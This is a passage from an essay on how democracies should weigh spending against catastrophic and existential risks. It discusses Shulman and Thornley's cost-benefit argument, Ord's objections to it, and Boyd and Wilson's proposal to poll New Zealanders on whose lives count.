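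Shulman and Thornley list measures the United States could take, such as developing vaccines for the most threatening families of viruses, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, taking missiles off hair-trigger alert and funding research on AI safety. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

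To compare the benefit with the cost, they need a price for saving a life. Economists work out how much people will pay for a slightly lower risk of death, often from the extra wages that dangerous jobs command, and scale it up to the "value of a statistical life". The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Shulman and Thornley use the lowest. Their calculation has three steps:

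1. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Among 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the whole benefit arrives only at the end of the decade, and analysts discount it by 7% a year, it is worth $1.27 trillion divided by $1.07^{10}$, or $646 billion today.

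The package is therefore worth more than it costs, even if nobody cares about foreigners or future generations. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans alive today. With less cautious assumptions, including a reduction of 0.5 points, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

The 0.1 points is the weakest number, and Shulman and Thornley defend it mainly by saying that it is a low bar. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even at about 0.06 points, so a citizen who thinks they are a little too hopeful about what governments can achieve could reasonably vote no. The dispute over evidence also affects the 17%, which falls to about 8% without AI. More than half the danger therefore comes from the risk that Porter and Gibbons considered open to debate.

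The pandemic measures are easier to justify. The world has had about one pandemic as bad as COVID-19 per century, and COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate. If the country could lower the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8%, it would be worth spending up to $32 billion a year. The proposed measures cost less than that. Citizens can check this argument without trusting any forecast about unprecedented events, so it probably comes about as close to satisfying Rawls's rule as an argument for catastrophe policy can.

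### Why not spend more

The utilitarian will think even twenty times the cost understates the case, because the calculation leaves out nearly everyone who might ever live. Shulman and Thornley reply that a government acting on his view would have to go much further than he might expect. It might pay researchers large salaries not to develop risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave and would train to restart civilisation. It would raise taxes and cut medical care, pensions and parks to pay for this. They call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it going.

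Cost-benefit analysis can leave room for people's moral commitments by counting their altruistic willingness to pay, meaning what they would pay to help others. Government analysts have sometimes done this already. When the US Department of Justice assessed a rule on access to buildings for disabled people, it considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to help those who do. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for the sake of the distant future, the government could spend up to $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a few survivors of a catastrophe could begin to rebuild. Utilitarians can try to raise that figure by persuading people.

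Shulman and Thornley think he would lose little by accepting this arrangement, because the best measures pass the ordinary test anyway and each further measure reduces the risk by less. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it spreads, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the overall risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would reduce it by only another quarter of a point.

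Averaging what people would pay appeals to the committee because each member can register what she cares about without defending it. The Thomist's $5 might come from natural law and the utilitarian's from the $10^{17}$ lives. But the average hides opposition and differences in wealth. The antinatalist would pay to stop the refuges, and it is not obvious whether analysts should subtract her money. Richer people can also offer more, which gives their views more weight in the average.

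Shulman and Thornley ask longtermists to commit themselves to this limit in politics, partly out of respect for their fellow citizens' preferences and partly because others will otherwise fear that longtermists would go too far if they gained power. This commitment would pass Rawls's test of dominance, but that might not comfort the Thomist. Suppose utilitarians become 60% of the population and would each pay $5,000 a year for the distant future, while everyone else would pay nothing. The average is $3,000, so the limit would permit spending nearly $1 trillion a year, and the utilitarians could tax the Thomist for her share without breaking their commitment.

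### Ord's reply

In an online discussion of a draft of the chapter, Ord denied that concern for the future has to lead to extreme demands. He argued that many moral views already treat extinction as specially bad, including views based on what we owe to past generations. Someone can also believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still accept limits on what a government may force anyone to sacrifice. Ord's own proposals are modest. He has suggested that the world spend at least a hundred times more on existential risk than it does now, which would be more than it spends on ice cream, and that 1% of the world's output might be a good longer-term target.

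Thornley answered that he and Shulman were referring specifically to the argument that adds up the enormous number of good lives extinction would prevent. He agreed that other arguments avoid extreme conclusions, but said that they do not establish how much an intervention must reduce risk, per billion dollars spent, to be worth government funding. This is a fair challenge to the coalition of doctrines described earlier. A Thomist who thinks extinction would be a total moral failure and a conservative who thinks it would betray the dead both give a reason to spend more than the ordinary test allows, but neither specifies how much more.

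Ord also objected to the phrase "democratically unacceptable". He preferred "infeasible" if it means that voters would throw the government out. If it means that officials do wrong when they act on moral grounds the public does not yet share, he disagreed, because we admire leaders who did this, for example in ending slavery. Thornley replied that he saw nothing undemocratic in arguing on behalf of future people, but that it would be wrong, as well as impractical, for a government to go far beyond what citizens are willing to pay. He meant this only of safety programmes that impose a heavy burden, not of small, inefficient ones.

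On this point Thornley is closer to Rawls, although willingness to pay is a crude stand-in for reasons that people could accept. A citizen may be unwilling to pay for something she could not reasonably reject, such as a fair trial for someone she hates. Similarly, in Ord's example, slaveholders would have paid a great deal to keep slavery, but nobody thinks abolition should have waited until they would pay less.

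Ord's other criticism was that the same package would fail the test badly in Britain. Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States, and its government puts a much lower value on a statistical life, which he also took to be about a fifth of the American figure. The package would therefore bring Britain only about a twenty-fifth of the benefit. Thornley answered that the original assumptions were very cautious and that countries could share the cost. Sharing would help, but the argument would then depend on international agreements, which Ord described as notoriously hard to reach.

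### Asking the public first

New Zealand is smaller still, and two researchers there have proposed that the government find out what its citizens value before it does the sums. Boyd and Wilson (2018), in *New Zealand Needs a Method to Agree on a Value Framework*, describe four positions a society might take:

- Future people's years of life count as much as ours.
- Future people's years count, but less than ours.
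- Only people now alive count, but all their remaining years count equally.
- Only people now alive count, and their next few years count most.

Boyd and Wilson think each of these may be defensible. They compare favouring the present with spending $100,000 on an operation for one's sister when the same money could save a thousand starving strangers, a choice few people would condemn. But they also argue that if distance in time weakens our obligations to the future, it should weaken our obligations to the past as well, yet New Zealand still pays to settle claims under an 1840 treaty with the Māori.

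The choice makes a large difference to the budget. In one of their examples, an existential threat has a 0.1% chance of occurring in the next year, and each year of life is worth NZ$45,000, roughly the country's output per person. They count 585 million years of life over the next thousand years, after discounting by 1% a year, of which 70 million belong to New Zealanders already alive. Eliminating the threat would then be worth

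$$0.001\times585\text{ million}\times\text{NZ}\$45{,}000\approx\text{NZ}\$26\text{ billion}$$

If only people alive today count, the same formula gives about NZ$3 billion. Two ministers who agree on the threat, its probability and the price of a year of life could still ask parliament for sums that differ by a factor of eight if they disagree about whose lives count.

Boyd and Wilson say that officials "cannot unilaterally decree morality", however good their evidence. They note that Bostrom expects most of the world's people to favour reducing existential risk once they have thought about it, and say that this should be tested. They propose interviews, surveys, citizens' juries and hui (Māori assemblies), and want researchers to ask people for their reasons as well as their verdicts. They also say the government must find out what Māori think, which a national average could easily hide.

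They propose a way to discover which framework best fits the views of New Zealanders, though it might be that no single framework does. If a majority favoured counting future lives equally, ministers would learn what is popular, but that result would not give a taxpayer who cares only about the living a reason to accept the larger bill unless she agreed that a fair public process may settle the matter. Rawls might allow such a process to settle an ordinary budget, which lies outside basic justice.

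Kerr, Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks*, reported that most New Zealanders want their government to plan for dangers such as nuclear conflict, engineered pandemics and AI. People who hold any of the four positions could want that, but a minister choosing between NZ$3 billion and NZ$26 billion would still need to ask them which lives they were counting.
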